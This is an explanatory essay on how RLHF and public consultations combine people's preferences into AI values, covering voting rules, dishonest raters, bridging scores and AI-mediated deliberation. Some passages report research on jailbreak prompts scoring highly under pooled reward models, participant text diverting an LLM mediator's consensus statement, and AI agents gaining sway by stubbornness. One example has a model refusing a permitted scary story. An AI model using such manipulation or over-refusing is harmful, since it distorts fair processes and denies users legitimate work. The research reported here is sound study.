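Step 5 balances the reward, *r*, against a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a setting called β controls the size of the penalty. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard solution, which multiplies each response's original probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the probabilities to total 100%.

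Suppose the model is equally likely to give A or B at the start, and 60% of raters prefer A. The reward model then scores A 0.41 points higher than B. After training, the chatbot gives A 60% of the time if β is 1, and 98% of the time if β is 0.1. By choosing a low β, the developer can turn a modest majority among the raters into near-unanimity in what users see.

### How the reward model adds up disagreement

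When raters disagree, the reward model still has to put the responses in a single order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this order follows the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. The proof assumes unlimited ratings, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

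The best-fitting scores make each response's predicted number of wins match its actual number. A response with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it also has a higher predicted total. The response that won most often in the data therefore gets the highest score.

The developer may not have intended to use a Borda count or any other voting rule. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that many machine learning systems combine people's preferences through such a rule without anyone examining whether it is a good one.

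With only two responses, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so it can harm a minority with more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts those who need the money. The ratings record which response each student preferred, but not how much it mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average strength of people's preferences from anonymous comparisons. They also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

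Pooling can also combine ratings made under different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. A reward model trained on both kinds of rating scored the harmful response above a safe one for 25% of these prompts, versus 4% for one trained only on the harm ratings. They reduced the 25% to 13% by training a model to predict a range of scores for each response and using the low end, but accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by about two percentage points.

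### Ten raters and three responses

With three or more responses, one can win the Borda count even though a majority of raters prefer another. Suppose six raters rank three responses X over Y over Z, and four rank them Y over Z over X. If a response gets two points for each first place and one for each second place, Y wins with 14 points to X's 12, although six of the ten raters prefer X to Y.

| Response | Points from the six | Points from the four | Total |
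|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Y | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Z | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Y wins 14 comparisons and X wins 12, although six of the ten raters prefer X to Y. If Z's score is 0, the Bradley-Terry formula gives X a score of about 1.24 and Y about 1.55. It therefore predicts that raters will choose Y over X 58% of the time, but only 40% did. One score per response can't reproduce the results of all three pairings, and here the scores rank Y above X, contrary to the majority's preference. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give each response and β is 0.1, training makes it give Y about 95% of the time.

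One explanation is that the four are lying. Suppose they really prefer Y to X and X to Z. If they had answered honestly, X would have won 16 to 14. But they see X as Y's main rival, so they choose Z whenever they compare it with X. This takes four points from X, so Y wins. Three liars would have been enough, since X would then have had 13 points to Y's 14. A minority has overturned the majority's choice, even though every rater answered honestly when comparing X with Y.

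The other explanation is that all ten raters are honest and whoever added Z changed the winner. If the raters had seen only X and Y, X would have won six to four. All ten prefer Y to Z, so Z can't win. But adding Z helps Y more than X, because Y beats Z every time and X beats Z only six times in ten.

The file of ratings is identical in both cases. By counting the direct comparisons between X and Y, the developer could tell that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is a dishonest minority or the choice of responses. The developer would also have to learn what the four raters really think of Z, for example by questioning them when they have nothing to gain by lying.

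The model may produce responses like Z fairly often without the developer adding them on purpose. If X and Y are equally common, Y gets the highest score only when Z makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. Increasing Z's share from 15% to 25% therefore changes the winner from X to Y, even though no rater has changed her mind. Shirali and colleagues proved the general result for DPO and showed that collecting more ratings doesn't solve the problem. In one of their examples, raising a third response's share from 2% to 4% changed which of the other two ranked higher.

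They found the same sensitivity in preferences estimated from a real survey, in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count put "not too likely" first, although that answer was the second or third preference of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. A modest change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative produced a different winner. This calculation from survey answers doesn't show how often the same thing happens in a commercial chatbot.

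### What a dishonest rater can gain

The four liars need to know which responses are close rivals and roughly how everyone else will rate them. Real raters seldom know this much. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examine the worst that could happen if raters did know. The paper covers methods designed for raters who disagree, including one that estimates what each rater wants and chooses the response with the highest average satisfaction.

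Their simplest example has two raters, Ann, who cares only about detail, and Ben, who cares only about politeness. Response A contains half a unit of each, and response B contains three-quarters of a unit of detail and no politeness. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total satisfaction of 1, against 0.75 for B. But if Ann pretends to dislike politeness as much as she likes detail, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. Ann's actual satisfaction rises by 0.25, and Ben's falls by 0.5.

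With more raters, the damage can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. The rater does this by exaggerating their opinion of a feature that nobody, including them, cares about.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever get a better result by misreporting. But with *k* raters, any strategyproof method sometimes achieves no more than 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof relies on a theorem from voting theory, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular rater's preferences or always choose between the same two options, and either can be terrible for all but one rater.

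Kleine Buening and colleagues propose accepting a small incentive to lie in return for better results. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature of a response, then takes the median across raters. Suppose five raters value politeness at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both the average and the median are 3. If the last rater claims to value it at 50, the average rises to 12, but the median is still 3. The method also allows for uncertainty by assuming the least favourable estimates that are consistent with the data.

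The developer has to record who gave each rating and collect enough from each person to estimate her preferences. The possible gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so halving it takes four times as many. The guarantee about the quality of the result is even more demanding. One part of the possible error grows in proportion to the number of raters, so keeping that part constant while doubling the raters takes about four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. (Another part of the error shrinks as raters are added.)

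The method also makes the strong assumptions that satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features and that the chatbot can vary each feature independently. A median also gives no extra weight to strong feelings. If one student in five urgently needs to hear about Pell Grants and the rest slightly prefer not to, the median reflects the preference of the rest.

### When lying doesn't pay

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about ordinary RLHF with pooled ratings. They compare it with a lottery that picks a random rater for each question and gives the answer she chose. Under their assumptions, the trained model satisfies each person exactly as well, on average, as the lottery would. As raters' choices become free of random error, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule,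 meaning one under which no rater gains by lying. Lying doesn't help in such a lottery because it changes the answer only when the liar is picked, and then the chatbot gives an answer she dislikes.

This seems to contradict the example in which four liars made Y win. The difference is in how the chatbot uses the scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that it chooses between two responses with the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, rather than always giving the one with the higher score. Suppose the ten-rater chatbot works like this and has to choose equally often between X and Y, X and Z, and Y and Z. It would give each response this often:

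| Response | If the four are honest | If the four lie |
|---|---|---|
| X | 53% | 40% |
| Y | 47% | 47% |
| Z | 0% | 13% |

The lie doesn't make Y more common, and it replaces some of the X responses with Z, which the four like least. But if the developer trains the chatbot to give only the highest-scoring response, the same lie replaces X with Y, which is what the four want. A developer who sets β low, to push hard towards high reward, can therefore bring back the incentive to lie.

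The result also requires that users ask the same mix of questions the raters saw, and that people's preferences depend on a known set of features. Real raters make random errors, so the rule is only approximately strategyproof in practice.

The lottery rewards honesty, but it can still treat people badly. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when a few people feel strongly and the majority mildly disagrees, there is no limit to how far satisfaction under the lottery can fall below the best possible result. The loss was limited in the four real datasets they tried. But in one of them, which covered 2,387 people's preferences over chatbot responses, the lottery and ordinary RLHF both left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The lottery also draws only from people the developer recruited, so a company could fill the pool with people who share its views and get the result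 it wants without anyone lying.

### Raters without an opinion

Raters can also be honest without having a real preference. If they resemble the people whose survey answers Converse studied, some of their ratings are non-attitudes. Suppose 80 of 100 raters have no settled view and split evenly, while the other 20 all prefer A. A then wins 60 to 40. With β at 0.1, the chatbot would give A 98% of the time, although only a fifth of the raters preferred it.

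Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether ratings are preferences before considering how to combine them. They suggest checking whether a rater answers consistently at different times, with different wording, with the options in a different order, and across related questions. They applied the first two tests to existing datasets.

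The test over time used PRISM, in which people score chatbot responses. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical response to the same prompt more than once and given scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, because the content gave people no plausible reason to prefer anything. Another 14 they classified as preferences that raters had made up on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings, so the 57% figure can't be applied to PRISM ratings as a whole.

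The wording test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words, about 17% of rating pairs differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

In PluriHarms, such errors didn't cancel out the way random errors mostly would in a large sample. The more consistent half of the raters rated harm about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

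That is a large effect for seemingly routine data cleaning, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 can hardly be inconsistent by 15 points, so the filter may partly select people who find everything harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model. A developer who wanted a stricter chatbot could adopt the filter for that reason and call it quality control.

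Inattention probably explains some of the inconsistency, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and that it varied with the wording and the type of content. They also found that age, politics and other traits predicted almost none of it, so a developer can't avoid the problem by hiring a different kind of person.

They concede that many ratings are sound, particularly when one response is clearly better than the other. Comparing two specific answers can also be easier than answering an abstract survey question, and both of their datasets asked for scores rather than comparisons. Someone who scores the same greeting 10 one day and 100 the next might still reliably choose a correct answer over a wrong one. Ratings are most doubtful on political neutrality, harm and controversial advice, where the developer most needs to know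 what people value.

### Whose opinion a rating represents

Whether any of this is a problem depends partly on what the developer wants from the raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the developer's judgement to cases it has no time to consider, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have the authority to decide on the public's behalf.

OpenAI used raters to extend its own judgement when it trained InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Its researchers wrote in their 2022 paper that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". One criterion for choosing raters was agreement with the researchers at least 75% of the time. In a paper the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't screen them for agreement. Coyne reads this as treating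 the ratings as evidence.

If the ten raters in the example are there to extend the developer's judgement, being a majority doesn't entitle the six to X, and the developer may overrule all ten. If they are there to provide evidence of what a community thinks, a lie about Z makes that evidence less reliable. If they have authority to decide, a developer who adds Z to get the answer it wants is rigging the vote.

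Coyne argues that raters can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions. Removing raters who disagree with the developer would defeat the purpose. He also warns that a developer could present its chatbot's values as the raters' choice while keeping control of the result, and so appear to shift the blame for any harm onto them. Paid workers recruited and screened by a company can't give it a public mandate, which is one reason some developers have asked samples of the public to help write their models' rules.

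## How public consultations set AI values, and who controls the outcome

A developer that wants a model to reflect the public's values can ask people to vote on written rules, or infer rules from how people rank the model's responses. It can also have an AI system draft a statement that a group will accept, or give each person an AI agent to argue on their behalf. AI companies have tried all four methods. Each computes agreement differently and leaves different decisions to the organisers.

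### Voting on a constitution

In Constitutional AI, the developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses them to judge which of two responses is better. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this has an advantage over RLHF because the public can read and debate principles more easily than the choices of individual raters. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution. Anthropic said it wanted a constitution based on the preferences of people outside the company.

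The 1,002 participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) roughly matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. They also had to say that they had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this screen produced more junk answers. As a result, the participants were probably more interested in AI than most Americans. The researchers assumed that the screen would cause little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but many people who have heard of something have never discussed it.

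Participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements and can add their own. The organisers started with 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. In an earlier pilot without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed rules that didn't fit the task.

Huang and colleagues think the seed statements probably had little effect on the result, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. Nine of the 21 still reached the final constitution, alone or merged with similar statements. These included five of the seven based on Anthropic's constitution. Most are rules few people would oppose, such as not endorsing torture, so participants might have suggested them anyway.

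Participants submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. Some AI agents can now send emails, so the question is now practical, but the consultation has no votes on it.

### Counting agreement across groups

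Polis sorted the participants by their votes into two groups, A with 708 people and B with 386. (These add up to more than 1,002.) The organisers then gave each statement a "group-aware consensus" score by multiplying the shares of the groups that agreed with it:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

With more groups, there are more shares to multiply. Suppose that 65 of every 100 participants are in group A and 35 are in group B, which is close to the actual split:

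| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All participants agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98% | 60% | 85% | 0.59 |
| Second | 80% | 92% | 84% | 0.74 |

The first statement has slightly more supporters, but the second has a much higher score because both groups like it.

The organisers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement reaches if just over 85% of each group agrees. They matched the number partly because a constitution of similar length was less likely to cause problems in training. However, this made the level of agreement a public rule needed depend on how many ideas were in a company document.

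The median statement scored 0.70, close to the cut-off, so a small change in the number of ideas could have admitted or excluded quite a few statements. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or at most 139 per statement on average, so chance also affected the scores. If 90 people in group A and 49 in group B voted on a statement, and 85% of each group agreed, sampling error alone could move its score by about 0.1 in either direction.

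Three researchers then merged similar statements by hand and reworded the results as 75 principles, written as instructions beginning "Choose the response that...". Merging stopped an idea from gaining weight just because many people had suggested it, but it also removed a possible sign of how much people cared about it. The training gave no principle priority over another, and nobody asked participants what the model should do when two principles conflicted.

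The scoring also left out the subjects on which the groups disagreed. One seed statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither is in the constitution, so it gives the model no guidance on that choice. It does include "Choose the response that has the most good qualities," which nobody is likely to object to, but it's hard to see what a model would learn from it.

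### What changed in the trained model

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two did about equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. People judged the model trained on Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless. The gap was 22 Elo points, which means they would pick that model as the more harmless one in about 53% of comparisons.

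The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability, which participants had emphasised more than Anthropic had. According to the Claude 3 model card (2024), Anthropic later adopted a principle on disability rights from the exercise.

The public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points worse at matching Americans' political opinions, whether liberal or conservative. The lower score may reflect what participants wanted, because they had asked for an impartial assistant and the researchers think the model declined to give opinions more often as a result. People may not want a chatbot to share the majority's opinions.

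A model can apply a rule in a way that its supporters may not have intended. The public constitution includes "Choose the response that is least scary." In one test, the public's model refused to write a very scary story about death, while the other model wrote one. Participants had voted on the general rule without seeing how it would affect particular conversations, and the researchers suggest showing people examples of model behaviour next time. The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a specific principle.

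### What bridging rules stop

Group-aware consensus is a bridging rule, meaning it rewards agreement between groups that usually disagree. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the collective constitution as a kind of majority rule, but a statement needed more than a majority to pass. In the example above, a statement with 85% support failed because 40% of the smaller group didn't agree.

This protection gives each group a veto. Even if everyone in group A agrees with a statement, it fails when 107 of group B's 386 members disagree or pass. Those 107 people are about a tenth of all participants. A bloc can therefore keep a rule out of the constitution with far fewer people than it would need under simple majority voting.

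To get a rule in, the bloc has to control where its votes count. Suppose groups A and B have 50 members each, and 45 people in A and 30 in B support a certain rule. A bloc of 20 supporters now joins the consultation. Depending on how its members vote on other statements, the software could sort them in three ways:

| What the bloc does | Agreement in each group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stays away | A 90%, B 60% | 0.54 |
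| Votes like group A | A 93%, B 60% | 0.56 |
| Votes like group B | A 90%, B 71% | 0.64 |
| Forms its own group, and A and B merge | Everyone else 75%, bloc 100% | 0.75 |

Voting like group A hardly helps the bloc, since most of that group already supports the rule. Imitating group B makes the rule look more popular among its opponents. If a rule is unpopular in both groups, the bloc can split up and imitate both.

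In the last row, the bloc votes so unusually on other statements that the software treats the bloc as one of two groups and everyone else as the other. Group B can no longer block the rule, which passes the 0.723 cut-off although no genuine participant has changed their vote. This wouldn't work if the software recognised three groups, because the score would then be 0.9 × 0.6 × 1, or 0.54 again.

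The bloc needs a good idea of how the real groups vote and has to imitate them across dozens of statements. Its members also have to get into the consultation. Anthropic's participants came through a survey company, which makes this harder than in a consultation open to anyone, although fake respondents can get into paid surveys too. A crowd that coordinates to look divided can therefore get past a bridging rule, even though the rule is good at stopping crowds that vote the same way on everything.

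### Inferring rules from rankings

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best response. Participants didn't vote on rules or read the Model Spec, the long document that contains OpenAI's existing rules.

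For each prompt, participants ranked four responses and explained their choices. OpenAI generated three of them to represent different realistic opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. A participant who wanted a fifth kind of response could describe it in writing but couldn't rank it first.

OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. If agreement means putting two responses in the same order, random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

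The 80% figure is weaker evidence that people agree with the document itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training used data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Some of the 80% may therefore come from what the model had already learned about people's preferences.

The overall agreement rate also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose people agree with the rules 90% of the time on honesty and 60% of the time on political speech. If two-thirds of the prompts are about honesty, overall agreement is 80%. If two-thirds are about political speech, it falls to 70%, even though the people and the rules are the same. In the real study, agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while the gaps were mostly in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

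OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes and tested whether they brought the AI's ranking closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals to check whether it had understood their views.

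OpenAI's internal review then adopted some changes, postponed some and rejected others on principle or as impractical. OpenAI said that changes to its highest-level rules were less likely to pass. Some of this caution is justified. A participant who approves of one tailored political message may not be thinking about millions of them, and OpenAI says that people judged erotica without having to consider children's safety. But under Coyne's distinction between the roles raters can play, these participants supplied evidence for decisions that OpenAI kept the authority to make.

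A small bloc of participants would have had trouble changing the rules without persuading OpenAI's reviewers. The organisers had much more power, since they chose the prompts, responses and ranking model and decided which proposals to accept.

In February 2025, OpenAI had mentioned similar pilot studies with around 1,000 people. After the August study, it promised to include the adopted changes in the next version of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as still evolving and says the company is investing in collective alignment and other forms of public feedback. This commits OpenAI to keep seeking feedback but leaves it free to reject what it receives.

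### An election among drafts

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes a statement designed to win the approval of a group's members. In the experiments reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), people discussed British public policy rather than AI, but a developer could use the same procedure to write rules for a model.

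Groups usually had five members, who never spoke to one another. The procedure had these steps:

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, based on what they had written.
4. The system combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election to decide which drafts to show the group.
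5. The members ranked those drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
6. The system used the criticisms to write new drafts, and the members ranked those too.

The voting rule keeps several nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the Schulze method as an example. This method always chooses an option that beats every other one head-to-head, if there is one. For the ten raters whose Borda count made Y the winner, it would have chosen X, because six of them preferred X to either alternative.

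To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and appointed one member of each as a mediator. They trained the mediators and paid them a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the machine's, but participants still preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers allowed for length. In other groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time.

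Discussion through the machine also brought people's positions closer together, which didn't happen when they only read one another's opinions. Support for the majority position grew. The researchers found no sign that bias in the machine's statements explained these changes. A representative British sample gave similar results.

The system's designers can affect the result in several ways. They didn't require the first model to draft statements representing every viewpoint, so a group might have to choose among statements that all leave out the same concern. The second model may misjudge people who write unclearly or in non-standard English more often than others. The designers can also choose a voting rule that favours minorities. Tessler and colleagues found that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave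 minorities extra weight. Whether this extra weight is a flaw depends on what the group wants from the process.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) discusses critics who object to consensus as a goal. Volpe argues that Habermas never said discussion should be designed to end in consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that the training data, the target and the voting rule each contain a view of what discussion is for. The reply is that a group that must act together needs some shared text. But maximising approval favours leaving out whatever might reduce it, and Tessler and colleagues warn that this could produce short, bland statements in larger groups.

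For larger groups, they suggest splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, combine the statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results. Each stage would be easier to check, but whoever assigns the seats would gain power. If every stage simply followed its majority, a view could win with 216 supporters out of 1,000, seated six to a table at six tables in each of six clusters. The machine doesn't simply follow majorities, and random seating would make this arrangement very unlikely, but an organiser who chose the tables could get much closer to it.

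### Tampering with a consensus statement

Because an AI mediator reads all the contributions and writes the result, one participant's text can change how it reads everyone else's, which a ballot can't do in an ordinary election. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from a British deliberation experiment to simulate tampering, and found that text from a participant can divert the consensus statement that a language model writes. How well this works depends partly on how opinion in the group is divided, and defences make it less effective.

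The simulations show that a single participant might have more influence than a vote would give them, but not how often anyone has used this method in a real consultation. If participants rank the drafts themselves, as they did with the Habermas Machine, they can reject a statement that clearly misrepresents them. In a group of five, each person can also read all the contributions and compare them with the result. With 1,000 contributions, few people would notice that a widely shared concern was missing.

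### AI agents that represent people

The Habermas Machine saves the mediator's time, but participants still have to read drafts and write replies. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes letting an AI agent take part on someone's behalf because human attention is limited. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this with discussions of AI safety policy in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. An agent interviews a person and then speaks for them in a discussion with other people's agents, while another AI system drafts a policy and revises it as the agents talk.

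The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people wrote a policy in ordinary language. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. To get real disagreement, the researchers had to make the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities instead. More money for one priority then meant less for another, and the agents could not hide that trade-off with agreeable wording.

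In 5,947 budget discussions, an agent's influence was measured by how closely the final budget matched the one its simulated person wanted. If the person wants to split the money 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the group settles on 25% for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points, which add up to 40. Half of this, 20%, is the share of the budget that would have to move to give the person's preferred split, so the match is 80%.

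Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or give numbers for the preferences of the person they represented. Exaggerating those numbers worked less well than stating them honestly. Speaking later also increased influence, but arguing more analytically made no detectable difference. Among the five models tested, agents built on Anthropic's Claude had the most influence and those built on Mistral's model had the least.

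An organiser who controls the speaking order or assigns the models could therefore favour some participants without changing their opinions. A bloc could gain influence by sharing instructions that make its members' agents long-winded and stubborn, without using false identities or misstating what its members want. The advantage might cancel out if everyone did the same, but until then people who didn't know about the tactic would lose influence.

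A second experiment had 746 Americans try three ways of setting a budget. Afterwards they rated their satisfaction out of 10:

| Process | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Taking part directly in a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Sending an agent to the discussion | 6.9 |
| Being interviewed by one AI system, which then wrote the policy | 6.1 |

On these ratings, sending an agent closes just over half the gap between using the single AI system and taking part directly. On a longer satisfaction questionnaire, it closes 68% of the gap. Participants found sending an agent about as fair as speaking for themselves and generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one complained that their agent had been "steamrolled". About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system.

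Each participant was the only real person represented in the discussion, since the other agents spoke for invented people. The experiment therefore measured how each participant felt about the process, but it can't show whether a group of real people would get a policy that reflected all of them. The researchers also cite earlier work in which agents assigned different political positions drifted towards the model's leanings as they debated. If most people's representatives ran on the same model, its developer could influence both sides of the discussion.

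### The organisers' defence

Organisers can reply that every consultation needs someone to frame it. Anthropic's pilots without seed statements confused people, and those without screening attracted junk responses. Someone also has to decide when two statements mean the same thing and how many rules a model can use. Leaving these decisions to participants would require another consultation with its own organisers. Huang and colleagues list their main decisions, had several people merge the statements independently, and do not claim that the result is the will of the American public.

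The more important defence is that outsiders can check the work. Huang and colleagues released the anonymised votes and their code, and Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the resulting rules. OpenAI published its participants' responses, and DeepMind published its questions and data. With the Polis votes, anyone can move the cut-off or use a different counting rule and see which principles change. The published lists made it possible to count how many seed statements ended up in the constitution. But detailed voting records would also help a bloc learn how to imitate the groups in a later consultation.

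A recount can only use the answers the organisers collected. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's published rankings with later versions of its rules and look for places where the company overruled its participants. But they can't find out how those participants would have ranked a response OpenAI never showed them, or how the Americans who failed Anthropic's screening questions would have voted.

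## When a majority's values are its own, and how to test it

A recount can show whether an organiser added up people's answers correctly, but not whether the opinions behind them were the people's own. Even genuine wills come from past influences, as Schumpeter conceded, so "uninfluenced" can't be the standard. Philosophers and political theorists have proposed others, and they give different verdicts on cases like this one:

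A company wants to buy a town's waterworks, and at first 35% of residents favour the sale. The company then buys the only local newspaper, which for two years prints accurate stories about leaking pipes and the cost of repairs, but nothing about a nearby town where water bills rose by 40% after a similar sale. A confidential poll of a random sample now finds 60% in favour. Without the campaign, support would have stayed at 35%. The campaign shaped this majority, although nobody lied or forged poll answers.

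### Taking people at their word

The simplest standard is what people say they want, and the town says it wants to sell. Its residents pay the bills and drink the water, so nobody else has a better claim to decide. If the council could set aside the 60% majority because those voters had missed a relevant fact, it could set aside any vote it disliked, since every voter has missed some relevant fact.

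The main objection is that people may have learned to want only what they can get. The political theorist Jon Elster called such wants adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. These preferences form without the person noticing, unlike those that come from a deliberate effort to be content with less. The economist Amartya Sen gave a related example from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine began. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, who were among the most deprived people in the region.

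People can settle for second best without adapting their preferences to it. A resident who says "I'd rather keep the waterworks, but we can't afford the repairs" still prefers public ownership. Another may have persuaded himself that public ownership was never worth having. If a government grant made the repairs affordable and he promptly wanted to keep the waterworks, his earlier view was probably resignation. Elster used such reversals to distinguish adaptation from learning, since people who have tried both options and learned which they like shouldn't switch back whenever their options change.

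In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes argued that the powerful can prevent complaints from arising by influencing what people notice, believe and want. He called this the "third dimension" of power. Dahl had studied who wins open disputes, and Bachrach and Baratz had added the power to keep disputes off the agenda. Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to U.S. Steel, which dominated Gary and hardly had to say anything about pollution.

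Lukes thought it safe to assume that people would rather not be poisoned. But Gary's steelworkers might have understood the risk and cared more about their jobs. An outsider who says the company worked against their real interests has to claim to know those interests better than they did. If the workers disagree, she can treat their disagreement as further evidence of the company's power, so nothing could prove her wrong. Lukes recognised the need for evidence and suggested looking at how people behave when control over them relaxes. In the waterworks case, a critic would have to show that supporters change their minds when they hear from someone other than the company.

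### What people would want if they knew more

Another standard is whether a desire would survive full information and reflection. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy". For example, a woman who avoids a career only because her parents sneered at it might lose her aversion after seeing what the work is like.

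Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, applied a similar idea to whole populations in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this can hand him box B without imposing her own values on him. The approach is attractive because it corrects people's mistakes according to what they themselves care about.

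This test is much harder to apply when nobody knows which facts matter. Suppose 18 of every 60 supporters of the sale would change their minds on learning about the nearby town's bills. Support would drop from 60% to 42%. The company replies that bills rose there because the new owner finally replaced the pipes, and 10 of the 18 change back, bringing support to 52%. Another fact could reverse the majority again, and no experiment can give residents all the facts, so whoever decides when they know enough can decide the result.

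In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) classify Yudkowsky's proposal as choosing one "privileged" set of values. They argue that a further problem is that pursuing a person's chosen values can change those values. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if an AI assistant helped him become one, he would come to hate the life. The assistant would have changed his values by helping him act on them.

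### Opinions formed in fair discussion

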